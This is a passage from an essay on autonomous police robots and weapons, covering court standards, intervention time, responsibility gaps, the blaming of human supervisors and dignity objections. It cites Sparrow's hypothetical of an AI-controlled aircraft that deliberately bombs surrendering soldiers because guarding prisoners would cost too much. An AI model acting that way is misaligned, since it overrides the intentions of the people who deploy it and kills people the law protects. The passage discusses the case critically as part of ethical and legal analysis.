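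A machine could easily make the same mistake about a man running out of a shop, but the reasons for excusing it would be weaker. Joh points out that courts defer to officers partly because human judgement is fallible under stress, and that robots don't feel fear, disgust or anger. She asks whether the law should therefore allow them a narrower range of reasonable mistakes. Isaacs and colleagues distinguish rules that constrain police from rules that empower them. An unlawful search does the same harm whether an officer or a robot carries it out, so the constraining rules should generally apply to robots too. Many of the empowering rules exist because officers face danger. For example, an officer may pat down a suspect for weapons to protect herself, which a robot has little need to do. Likewise, shooting at a robot hardly justifies force in return, though shooting at an officer may.

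This argument removes only part of the allowance for split-second judgements. When a gunman aims at a bystander, the urgency comes from the danger to the bystander, so a robot has as little time to act as an officer would. In the airsoft game, the drone's maker could not claim that the drone feared for its own safety, but could say that there was no time to wait because a man was in front of the rifle.

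In a draft paper, *Will #BlackLivesMatter to Robocop?*, Peter Asaro (2016) raises a problem that comes before these, which is deciding which standard the programmers should use. He imagines building a robot officer to see what it would take. Engineers can already make a machine that aims and fires fairly accurately, he writes, but it is far harder to make one that fires only when force is necessary, at the right person and in proportion, because existing standards depend on judging someone's capacity and intention to do harm. Even if the engineers succeeded, the robot would be only as good as its rules. Asaro argues that US federal, state and local policies all fall short of the international standards, and that perfect obedience to most of these policies would be "dangerous and downright scary". Officers sometimes hold back when the rules would let them shoot, and a robot that fired whenever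 it was allowed to would remove that restraint.

A manufacturer would probably compare the robot with current police practice, which Asaro calls a very low bar. This is a fair objection to making current practice the target. It is a less convincing reason to reject a robot that would injure fewer people, though nobody has shown that one would.

### Whose judgement a court would assess

Under *Graham*, a judge considers what a reasonable officer on the scene would have done. When the imagined drone shoots the airsoft player, no officer is on the scene, and the officer who launched the drone made no decision about her. A judge could imagine an officer in the drone's place and ask whether that officer might reasonably have fired. The shooting might well be judged reasonable, since a convincing replica pointed at a man would fool many people.

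But the police department would then benefit from an allowance for hurried human judgement, even though no human had made one. The relevant human decision came months earlier, when somebody set the confidence level the software must reach before the drone fires. If the software's confidence estimates are accurate and the threshold is 90%, up to one in ten of the people the drone shoots will be holding something other than a gun. At 99%, it will be at most one in a hundred, but the drone will fail to stop more of the real gunmen. Whoever chose the threshold had weeks to think about it, and a judge has no reason to excuse the choice as a split-second one.

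Courts can take such earlier decisions into account to some extent. In *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), which Heyns discusses, British soldiers killed suspected terrorists who they honestly but mistakenly believed were about to set off a bomb. The European Court of Human Rights found that the shooting didn't violate the right to life, but that the poor control and organisation of the operation did. By the same reasoning, sending out an armed drone that nobody can stop could violate the right to life even if the shot looked justified on the drone's video.

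American law has moved a little in this direction. In *Barnes v. Felix*, decided in May 2025, the Supreme Court rejected a rule that limited judges to considering the moment of the threat, and told them to consider the events leading up to it as well. The Court didn't decide whether an officer's own part in creating the danger makes the force less reasonable, which is the question that would matter most to a drone's victim.

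### A roadblock and a spring gun

Two older American cases about unattended devices suggest that courts would reject a department's argument that the drone used force and its officers did not.

In *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989), police were chasing a man in a stolen car. His family said the police put an 18-wheel truck across both lanes of a highway, behind a bend and without lights, and aimed a police car's headlights so that he couldn't see it. He crashed into the truck and died. The Supreme Court held that the police had seized him, because they had stopped him by "means intentionally applied". Setting up the roadblock was enough, even though no officer did anything at the moment of the crash.

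By the same reasoning, a department that arms a drone and sends it out to stop people has seized anyone the drone stops. This is true even if nobody meant to stop that particular person, because the Court noted that police can seize someone they didn't intend to, as long as the seizure itself is deliberate. But the Court also said that if a parked police car slips its brake and pins a passer-by to a wall, he probably has an ordinary injury claim and not a constitutional one. The same would presumably apply if a short circuit set off a drone's Taser in its charging dock. The hard cases lie between these, for example when a software fault makes an armed drone on patrol fire at someone it hasn't classified as a threat.

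In *Brower*, the Court decided only that there was a seizure. It sent the question of whether the roadblock was reasonable back to the lower court.

*Katko v. Briney* (1971) helps with that second question, although it was a private lawsuit in Iowa and doesn't bind police. After a series of break-ins, a couple wired a shotgun to a bedroom door in an empty farmhouse. The gun badly wounded a man who had come to take old bottles and jars. The couple could not lawfully have shot him for stealing if they had been in the bedroom, and the Iowa Supreme Court upheld $30,000 in damages against them on the principle that people may not do with a device what they would have no right to do in person.

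The couple were somewhere else when the gun went off, but setting it up still counted as their act, and they bore the risk of who would open the door. A police department could say that its drone is much more discriminating, because it fires only at people its software classifies as armed attackers. That is a real difference, but the drone could still do worse than a person at the scene. An officer in the abandoned building might have noticed that the players were laughing or wearing goggles, and decided not to shoot.

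Police dogs are another precedent, since a dog also chooses its own movements once its handler releases it. Isaacs and colleagues describe a man who sued after officers released a dog on him while he sat with his arms raised. He cited an earlier ruling that police may not release a dog on someone lying down, but the court didn't consider the two cases similar enough. It compared them by what the suspect was doing when officers released the dog. However, a handler usually sees the suspect before releasing the dog, while an officer who launches a drone may not know whom it will find.

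None of these precedents depends on whether anybody could have intervened in the last few seconds, so a court can attribute the drone's shot to the police without the time-based definition. Time matters when the court asks whether the police acted reasonably. The court then examines the decisions to program, arm and launch the drone and, if the drone's supervisor could have vetoed the shot in time, her failure to do so.

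### A robot can wait

The best argument for armed police robots is that they don't have to protect themselves. An officer who faces a man with a knife may shoot because he could reach her within seconds. A robot can let him come closer, and if he destroys it, the city loses only equipment. Isaacs and colleagues cite supporters who also argue that officers make better decisions when they aren't afraid for their lives, and that a robot can get close enough to use a Taser where an officer at a safe distance would need a gun.

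There is some evidence that waiting and watching helps. In Chula Vista, California, which sends drones to emergency calls, someone reported a man waving a gun. The drone's operator saw that it was a cigarette lighter and told the officers before they arrived. For the most serious calls, the city's drones arrived in 3.9 minutes on average and its ground units in 6.3, which gives the operator more than two minutes to observe the scene before officers get there. In 2016, the Los Angeles County sheriff's department used a robot to disarm a barricaded hostage-taker.

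In each of these examples, though, the robot was useful because it gave people time. If a robot can wait, its operator usually has time to think, so the argument supports remote control or human approval and gives little support to a robot that fires by itself. The exception is when a bystander or hostage is in immediate danger and could die while the robot waits for a person to decide.

Where the police send an autonomous drone affects how often it would get those cases right. Suppose drones on patrol watch 100,000 people, ten of whom are about to shoot someone. The software recognises nine of the ten, but it also wrongly identifies one in every thousand of the other people as an attacker. The drones would then fire at nine attackers and about 100 people who were no threat. If the police sent the same drones only to buildings where witnesses had reported a gunman, and the drones saw 1,000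 people there, including ten attackers, they would fire at nine attackers and about one other person. These figures are invented, and the error rate would probably be worse in a building full of panicking people, but they show why someone might reasonably support the second use and oppose the first.

Remote control has its own risks. Isaacs and colleagues warn that operators may use force more readily when they see the suspect only on a screen, and they quote a military drone pilot who compared the work to a video game. Sharing the decision among several people watching remotely could make each feel less responsible, or it could let the calmest person prevail. Isaacs and colleagues call for more study, which seems right because the evidence comes mostly from war.

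Joh adds that a human in the loop may achieve little if that person can't tell why the software classified someone as dangerous. She favours banning police robots that decide for themselves to use force, at least until there are policies on control, security and accountability. She also doubts that American police would accept a permanent ban on lethal robots once criminals start using armed robots.

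### Bills and model rules

In 2023 Isaacs and colleagues found hardly any American laws on ground-based police robots. A New York bill would have prohibited robotic force, a Californian one would have required police to get approval from local elected officials before using armed robots, and a Rhode Island one would have banned police robots except in narrow circumstances. Twenty states had laws on police drones, mostly about warrants. Only seven of those dealt with weapons, although federal aviation rules already prohibited arming drones. According to Asaro, North Dakota's bill originally banned weapons on police drones, but legislators amended it in 2015 to permit "non-lethal" ones, including Tasers and tear gas.

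As Isaacs and colleagues describe these bills, their rules depend on whether the robot is armed, what the police use it for or who authorised it. None of those rules depends on how much time a person has to intervene.

The moratorium in the Policing Project's *Force* applies whether or not a robot is autonomous. It would forbid police to arm a robot against people, use one in a way that is reasonably likely to injure someone, or physically threaten anyone with it. A separate rule would stop robots from deliberately touching people without consent or blocking their way, except in search and rescue or to keep them from a hazard. That rule would cover Joh's detaining vehicle, which paragraph 25 does not cover. Jay Stanley (2022) of the American Civil Liberties Union takes the same approach, writing that police should not use robots to "kill, subdue, push, constrain, or otherwise control or harm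 people".

The Policing Project gives two reasons for a moratorium: police in the United States face too little oversight and liability, and nobody knows enough yet about how armed robots affect people. It suggests that a task force could study the matter during the moratorium. Either bad policy or good research could end the moratorium early, and legislators would then need rules for the robots they allow.

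The organisation's rules on unarmed functions come closer to defining human control. Under the Policing Project's *Accountability*, human operators would decide where a robot patrols and how it interacts with people, and the system would log their commands automatically. The robot could still avoid obstacles by itself, but operators would have to keep "a reasonable degree of control". According to a footnote, courts have probably not yet had a chance to define this phrase precisely, and the footnote suggests that they look to research on how people work with robots. Neither set of rules contains a time condition, but that research could supply one, for instance from measurements of how long operators take to understand a scene.

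Isaacs and colleagues would ban all lethal autonomous weapons for police. If a legislature allowed any other robotic force, they would require the weapon to stay locked until a supervisor had approved its use and certified that it complied with the guidelines. In a shooting, however, this certificate could mean as little as the hurried approvals in military targeting. They also recommend defining police robots narrowly, so that a department that wants a new type has to ask its elected officials again. A narrow definition works better for permissions than for bans, because a manufacturer can design around a narrow ban.

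A legislature that wants to allow some robotic force could combine these ideas in a single condition. A robot may use force on a person or restrain them only if an officer has judged from current information that the law permits it against that person, and has had enough time to refuse. The Policing Project's audit logs could help enforce this if they recorded when the pictures reached the officer and when she answered. The drone with a standing order to fire if the man pulls a knife would not meet this condition, even though an officer chose him as the target.

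A drone that could have saved the bystander in the car park would also have to hold its fire while the man shot, because it would have two seconds to act and its supervisor would need eight. Legislators could make an exception for attacks already under way, such as a gunman moving through a school, where an officer can judge the threat once and her judgement remains correct for minutes. She could then authorise force against that one man until he drops the gun, and the drone's software would have to recognise when he does.

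## Responsibility and dignity when no one can intervene

A court can hold a police department liable for a drone that fired before anyone could stop it. That doesn't settle whether any person deserves blame for the shot, or whether killing someone this way is wrong even if he was a lawful target. The time-based definition covers machines that nobody can stop in time. If this distinction matters morally, killing with such a machine should be worse, or harder to hold someone responsible for, than killing with one that a supervisor has a minute to stop.

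Soldiers have probably already died in attacks where no one could intervene. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack about two years earlier in which ten drones flew into a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, and killed at least two combatants whom software had identified as targets. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that once such drones are launched at a chosen area, "we know everything will be dead" there. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that international law is about human decisions and does not adequately cover attacks like this one. But if Kokhanovskyy's description is accurate, blame is fairly easy to assign, because a person who launches the drones knowing they will kill everyone in the area has decided to kill those people.

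### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), worried about cases in which nobody has made such a decision. His argument has three steps:

1. A person deserves blame for what a machine does only if she had control over it.
2. Nobody had control over what this machine did.
3. So nobody deserves blame for it.

For Matthias, control means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely between alternatives based on them. A supervisor who needs eight seconds to stop a drone that fires after three has no control in this sense, because when it fires she hasn't yet understood the scene and has no alternative to choose. The time condition therefore establishes the second step, at least for her.

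Matthias gives the example of a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, we don't blame the technician or anyone else, and society bears the cost. He also mentions machines that work too fast for people to control in real time, such as the system that runs 16 lifts in a 90-floor building.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the argument about responsibility to war crimes. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Blaming the programmers may be unfair, because they may have warned the army that this could happen, and they could neither predict nor control what the machine would learn. The officer who sent the aircraft took a known risk,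 like a gunner whose shell may land off target, but Sparrow thinks blaming her becomes less fair as the machine makes more of its own choices. Punishing the machine makes sense only if it can suffer in such a way that we would feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent.

Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical. He argues that someone must be able to take responsibility for each death in war, because otherwise we treat our enemies "like vermin", and because their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why.

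In Sparrow's example, the responsibility gap arises because the machine acts on reasons of its own and learns from experience, not because it is fast. He says that "fire and forget" weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other modern long-range weapons, although nobody can call them back. Matthias is also mainly concerned with learning. A gap opens only if a machine is both too unpredictable for people to control in advance and too fast for them to control at the last moment.

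| | Someone can stop the shot in time | Nobody can stop the shot in time |
|---|---|---|
| **Users can predict what it will attack** | the user and the supervisor can answer for it | the user can answer for it |
| **Users can't predict what it will attack** | the supervisor can answer for it | possibly nobody can |

The ship's gun fires too quickly for anyone to intervene, but the captain knows roughly what it will shoot at when she switches it on. A patrol robot that keeps learning is harder to predict, but if it counts down for two minutes before firing, someone has time to stop it. If the same robot fired at once, it would be both hard to predict and too fast to stop. The time-based definition counts both the gun and the fast robot as autonomous, so it includes machines, such as the gun, for which there is no responsibility gap.

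### The decision to deploy

Even when a robot acts too fast for anyone to stop it, somebody decided to put it on the street. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but we blame him because he chose to drive. A police chief who sends out a learning robot that nobody can stop is in a similar position, and she may have had weeks to think about it. She couldn't predict that it would fire its Taser at a jogger, but she knew it was unpredictable, which was a good reason not to send it. Unpredictability therefore makes her decision more reckless, whereas Sparrow thinks it makes blaming her less fair.

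Sparrow replies that this treats a machine that chooses its targets like a shell with poor aim. He compares such machines to child soldiers. If an adult sends a child to assassinate someone, the child may be more likely than a bomb to kill the right person, but still makes choices that the adult doesn't control and is too young to be fully responsible for them. The comparison doesn't help Sparrow much, since hardly anyone would excuse the adult, and recruiting young children to fight is itself a war crime. It does show that the adult's offence is sending the child, and that he may not be guilty of everything the child then does. Likewise, the police chief is to blame for exposing the public to the robot, and she would be just as reckless if by luck it never hurt anyone.

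Someone can die even when the decision to deploy was reasonable. Suppose tests show that a munition hits the wrong target once in 1,000 launches, and every alternative is worse. An officer uses it with care and it kills a farmer. Nobody is to blame, and an army that launches 5,000 of them should expect about five such deaths. Artillery also causes deaths for which nobody is to blame. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war, and condemns only weapons for which it is *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible. That doesn't include a munition with a known error rate, but it might include one that keeps learning, because the tested error rate may no longer apply.

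Matthias uses a candle to explain why testing matters. With an operating manual, even an unwritten one, the user knows what a product will do, so control passes to her. If she burns her house down with a candle, she is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. If a machine changes after it is sold, its manual becomes inaccurate. Freezing the machine's software would keep the manual accurate, and would do more to close the responsibility gap than allowing more time to intervene when nobody is watching.

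An army could also name someone in advance who will answer for whatever the machine does. Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015) suggests that this would give victims a remedy but might be unfair to the person named. The unfairness is small if the army only has to pay compensation, but serious if an officer could go to prison. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) notes that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.

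Compensation may not be what the victim's family most wants. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, September 2026), Elke Schwarz traces "responsibility" to the Latin for pledging something in return. She understands it as a relation between people, in which someone answers to those affected by force and treats them as human beings instead of data points. She thinks the gap remains open, partly because attention has gone to legal compliance. The police chief can explain to the jogger why she sent the robot out, and an engineer may be able to explain what made it fire. But nobody judged that he in particular deserved to be fired on, so neither of them can give him that reason.

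### Tracking and tracing

Politicians and campaigners had demanded meaningful human control for years before anyone worked out in detail what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based their account on "guidance control", which the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed to explain when people are responsible for their own actions. Roughly, a person controls what she does if she acts from a capacity that responds to reasons. Someone about to eat a mushroom has this kind of control if she would stop on learning that it was poisonous, even if her action has causes that go back to her childhood.

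Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to actions that people carry out through machines. They set two necessary conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** it is always possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in designing or operating it, who understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold her responsible.

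A system can meet both conditions even if nobody can intervene while it acts. Suppose a captain wants her ship's gun to destroy missiles and spare airliners. If the gun reliably does so, and she understands how it tells them apart and when it might fail, she has meaningful control over it, even though she can't stop an individual burst. The gun on the USS *Jarrett* failed the tracking condition when it fired at a cloud of metal strips, because it didn't respond to the difference between the strips and a missile.

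The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado apparently did have time to prevent the launch, but the system didn't respond to the fact that the aircraft was friendly, and the crew didn't understand the system's weaknesses well enough to doubt it. A person may be "in the loop" and still have no meaningful control, for example if her job is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on", a phrase that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote from earlier work.

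Time matters on this account when the relevant facts can change. If a soldier drops his rifle five seconds before a drone attacks, his surrender is a reason to stop, and either the drone has to recognise it or a person has to be able to act on it in time. A veto is therefore one way to make a system responsive to human reasons, and how much the system needs one depends on what the software would miss. This also helps with a disagreement that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe. Some scholars think that careful planning under NATO's targeting procedures preserves human control, while Asaro and others want a person to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Careful planning may be enough when the target is a radar on an empty hill, but not when it is a soldier who could surrender after the planning is done.

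The account is harder to apply than a measure of the time available to intervene. It doesn't specify how reliable the tracking must be, and a gun that spares 999 of every 1,000 airliners is probably not reliable enough. People can also disagree about which reasons are relevant. But a regulator applying the account would at least test whether the weapon responds to the things its users care about, which the length of the intervention window can't show.

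### Blaming the supervisor

Philosophers worry that nobody will be responsible for a machine's mistakes, but after real accidents people often blame whoever was closest to the controls. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. A summary from EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, adds that this may happen by accident or on purpose.

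One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which happened after the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic. MIT Technology Review reports that investigators blamed both poor systems design and insufficient pilot training, but the public blamed only the pilots. Research had long shown that people are bad at taking over calmly at the last moment in an emergency.

The same could easily happen to the supervisor whose five drones all alert her at once. When she reaches the fourth, she has six seconds left and needs eight. The drone fires, and the log records that she was supervising it and didn't stop it. Her chief can truthfully tell reporters that a human had the power to prevent the shot.

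A time condition would make it harder to blame a supervisor for a drone she couldn't reach in time. The department would have to measure beforehand how long supervisors need to intervene, and it could not list her as the person in control of that drone. After an accident, she could show that she had too little time, and investigators would then have to ask who gave one person five drones. This is a stronger moral reason for a time condition than the responsibility gap, because it assumes only that people shouldn't be blamed for failing to do the impossible, not that nobody is to blame.

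The condition wouldn't protect someone who had time to intervene and wasted it. In 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone. They didn't charge the company, although its engineers had set the car's automatic emergency braking to stay off whenever the computer was driving. The driver could probably have prevented the death by watching the road, so she deserved some of the blame, but not necessarily all of it.

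A supervisor also needs protection when she had enough time but too little information, like the Patriot crews. The chief could also shield the wrong people by using the word "autonomous" to suggest that the machine alone was responsible. The time-based definition can identify a supervisor who did not control the shot, but a separate rule has to assign responsibility for it, for example to whoever approved the number of drones per supervisor.

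### The dignity objection

Many opponents of autonomous weapons would still object if someone could be held responsible for a death. Stop Killer Robots' *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2022) cites a global survey in which opponents most often gave the moral reason that machines "should not be allowed to kill". The December 2026 article on the Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog starts from the same principle, that machines should not decide who lives or dies.

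Christof Heyns defends this view in detail in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*. He separates whether machines *can* choose targets properly from whether they *should*. He gives several reasons to forbid weapons without meaningful human control, even if machines became better than people at choosing targets.

He takes the first from Asaro, who argues that the law implicitly permits lethal force only after a human has deliberated about it. Asaro reasons that people have no authority to kill without deliberating, so they can't delegate that authority to a machine.

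Heyns also objects to deciding on someone's death in advance and in the abstract. He compares this to a mandatory death penalty, in which a legislature condemns everyone who commits a certain crime and the judge can't consider the person in front of her. Similarly, in 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner shot down, partly because it violated the dignity of the people on board.

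Finally, a person attacked by a machine becomes an object to destroy and has nobody to appeal to. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler could easily have shot down a badly damaged American bomber, but he escorted it to safety instead. Heyns admits that most people under attack have no real chance of such mercy, but he thinks the hope of it matters and that autonomous weapons would remove that hope.

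If this argument is right, the machine's speed makes little difference. A machine that studies a man for an hour, records every step of its calculation and then kills him without a human decision treats him as an object just as much as one that takes a tenth of a second. A police officer who fires in four tenths of a second does not treat him as an object, or at least not for that reason. The patrol robot with the two-minute countdown is also objectionable if its supervisor is looking at another screen, although the time-based definition doesn't count it as autonomous. If she watches the countdown and deliberately lets it run, a person has at least considered the man.

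Heyns would accept a weapon whose human users can only program it and override it, provided they have enough time to use the override. He also thinks time is central to whether a killing is arbitrary, but there he means the time between a person's decision and the killing. On that view, a munition that kills someone six hours after launch is more troubling than a gun that fires a second after a sailor switches it on.

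### Replies to the dignity objection

Sharkey (2018) accepts that autonomous weapons can violate human dignity in several ways, but points out that other weapons and technologies do too. An artillery shell, for example, can't show mercy either. Since "dignity" also has several meanings, Sharkey advises opponents to combine the dignity argument with other objections.

The demand for deliberation has a similar problem in war. Heyns himself notes that commanders may attack people because they belong to the enemy's forces, without identifying each of them as a threat. A rifleman who shoots at distant figures in enemy uniform knows nothing about them as individuals. If his attack is compatible with their dignity, it isn't obvious why an attack by a machine that recognises the same uniform would violate it. Unlike a machine, the rifleman might still hesitate, but he might also shoot a prisoner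 out of hatred.

This reply is weaker in policing, where the law already requires a judgement about the particular person. ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems a threat to human dignity* (2018) quotes Heyns as calling the use of unmanned systems to deliver force in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity". The phrase seems too broad for a remote-controlled robot, since an officer may be watching the suspect closely and talking to him through its loudspeaker, but it fits the Taser drone that fires at the airsoft player while nobody is looking.

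In a later paper, *Robots and respect*, Sparrow found that most of the usual criticisms don't rule out ethical uses of autonomous weapons in limited roles against particular kinds of targets, though he thought using them against infantry in cities would probably remain wrong for the foreseeable future. He then looked for a better basis for objecting to these weapons in the respect that enemies owe each other. He concluded that the case for calling them evil in themselves was weaker than critics believed but still strong enough to justify a ban.

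Some campaigners prefer the dignity argument because better technology can't defeat it. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons Put Human Dignity First* makes this point, and adds that objecting only to civilian deaths implies that machines may kill soldiers as long as civilians are safe. However, because the dignity argument applies no matter how accurate a machine is, its supporters must also reject a machine that saves lives.

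### Machines that save lives

If a missile is five seconds from a frigate with 200 people aboard, requiring an officer to approve each burst from the ship's gun could kill them all. Shooting down the missile violates nobody's dignity, and the captain can answer for having switched the gun on. So one of the clearest examples of an autonomous device under the time-based definition is also among the least morally objectionable, as long as the gun doesn't mistake a piloted aircraft for a missile.

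Sparrow predicted in 2007 that people would often have too little time to make decisions on which survival depends. Once one country had weapons that didn't wait for human approval, others would have a strong incentive to copy them. This explains why armies may want fast weapons, but it justifies only some of them. The frigate's crew has five seconds because an enemy fired a missile at it. An army that wants to strike 1,000 targets a day has chosen its own pace, so it usually can't use lack of time as an excuse.

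The roboticist Ronald Arkin defends autonomous weapons on different grounds. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he argues that they could reduce civilian deaths because a robot doesn't have to protect itself. When it is unclear whether someone is a civilian, the robot can hold its fire and risk destruction, replacing "shoot first, ask questions later" with "first-do-no-harm". Heyns, who takes this argument seriously, describes a robot that moves closer to a suspicious person and fires only if that person fires first, whereas a frightened soldier might shoot at once. He also calls human compliance with the law of armed conflict "appallingly low".

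As with police robots, though, a machine that can wait before acting can often wait for a person to decide. The main exception in war is jamming, which may prevent the robot from contacting anyone, but a cautious robot could then hold its fire.

Heyns worries, as Asaro does about police robots, that a machine programmed to use all the force the law allows would kill people whom a human would have spared. Programmers could give it stricter rules, as Arkin's approach suggests, but a commander who is losing a battle may want to relax them.

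Heyns's position is hardest to defend when a machine does better without human control. He points out that we forbid torture even when it might save lives, and limit mass surveillance even when it might expose a terrorist plot. The comparison with torture is imperfect because the law never permits torture but does permit killing enemy soldiers, so the machine changes only how they die. Heyns answers that civilians would lose something too, because the machine will still kill some of them by mistake and perhaps nobody will be accountable.

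The strength of Heyns's position depends on how many more civilians would die if machines had to wait for human approval. Suppose that in a series of similar attacks, soldiers acting alone would kill ten civilians, a machine that waits for a person's considered approval would kill five, and the same machine acting alone would kill four. Heyns would allow the second option, and thinks that armies may even have a duty to use accurate machines under meaningful human control. Requiring approval would then mean one more death than letting the machine act alone, which someone might reasonably accept for the sake of accountability and dignity. If the figures were ten, nine and four, it would mean five more deaths, and his position would be much harder to defend.
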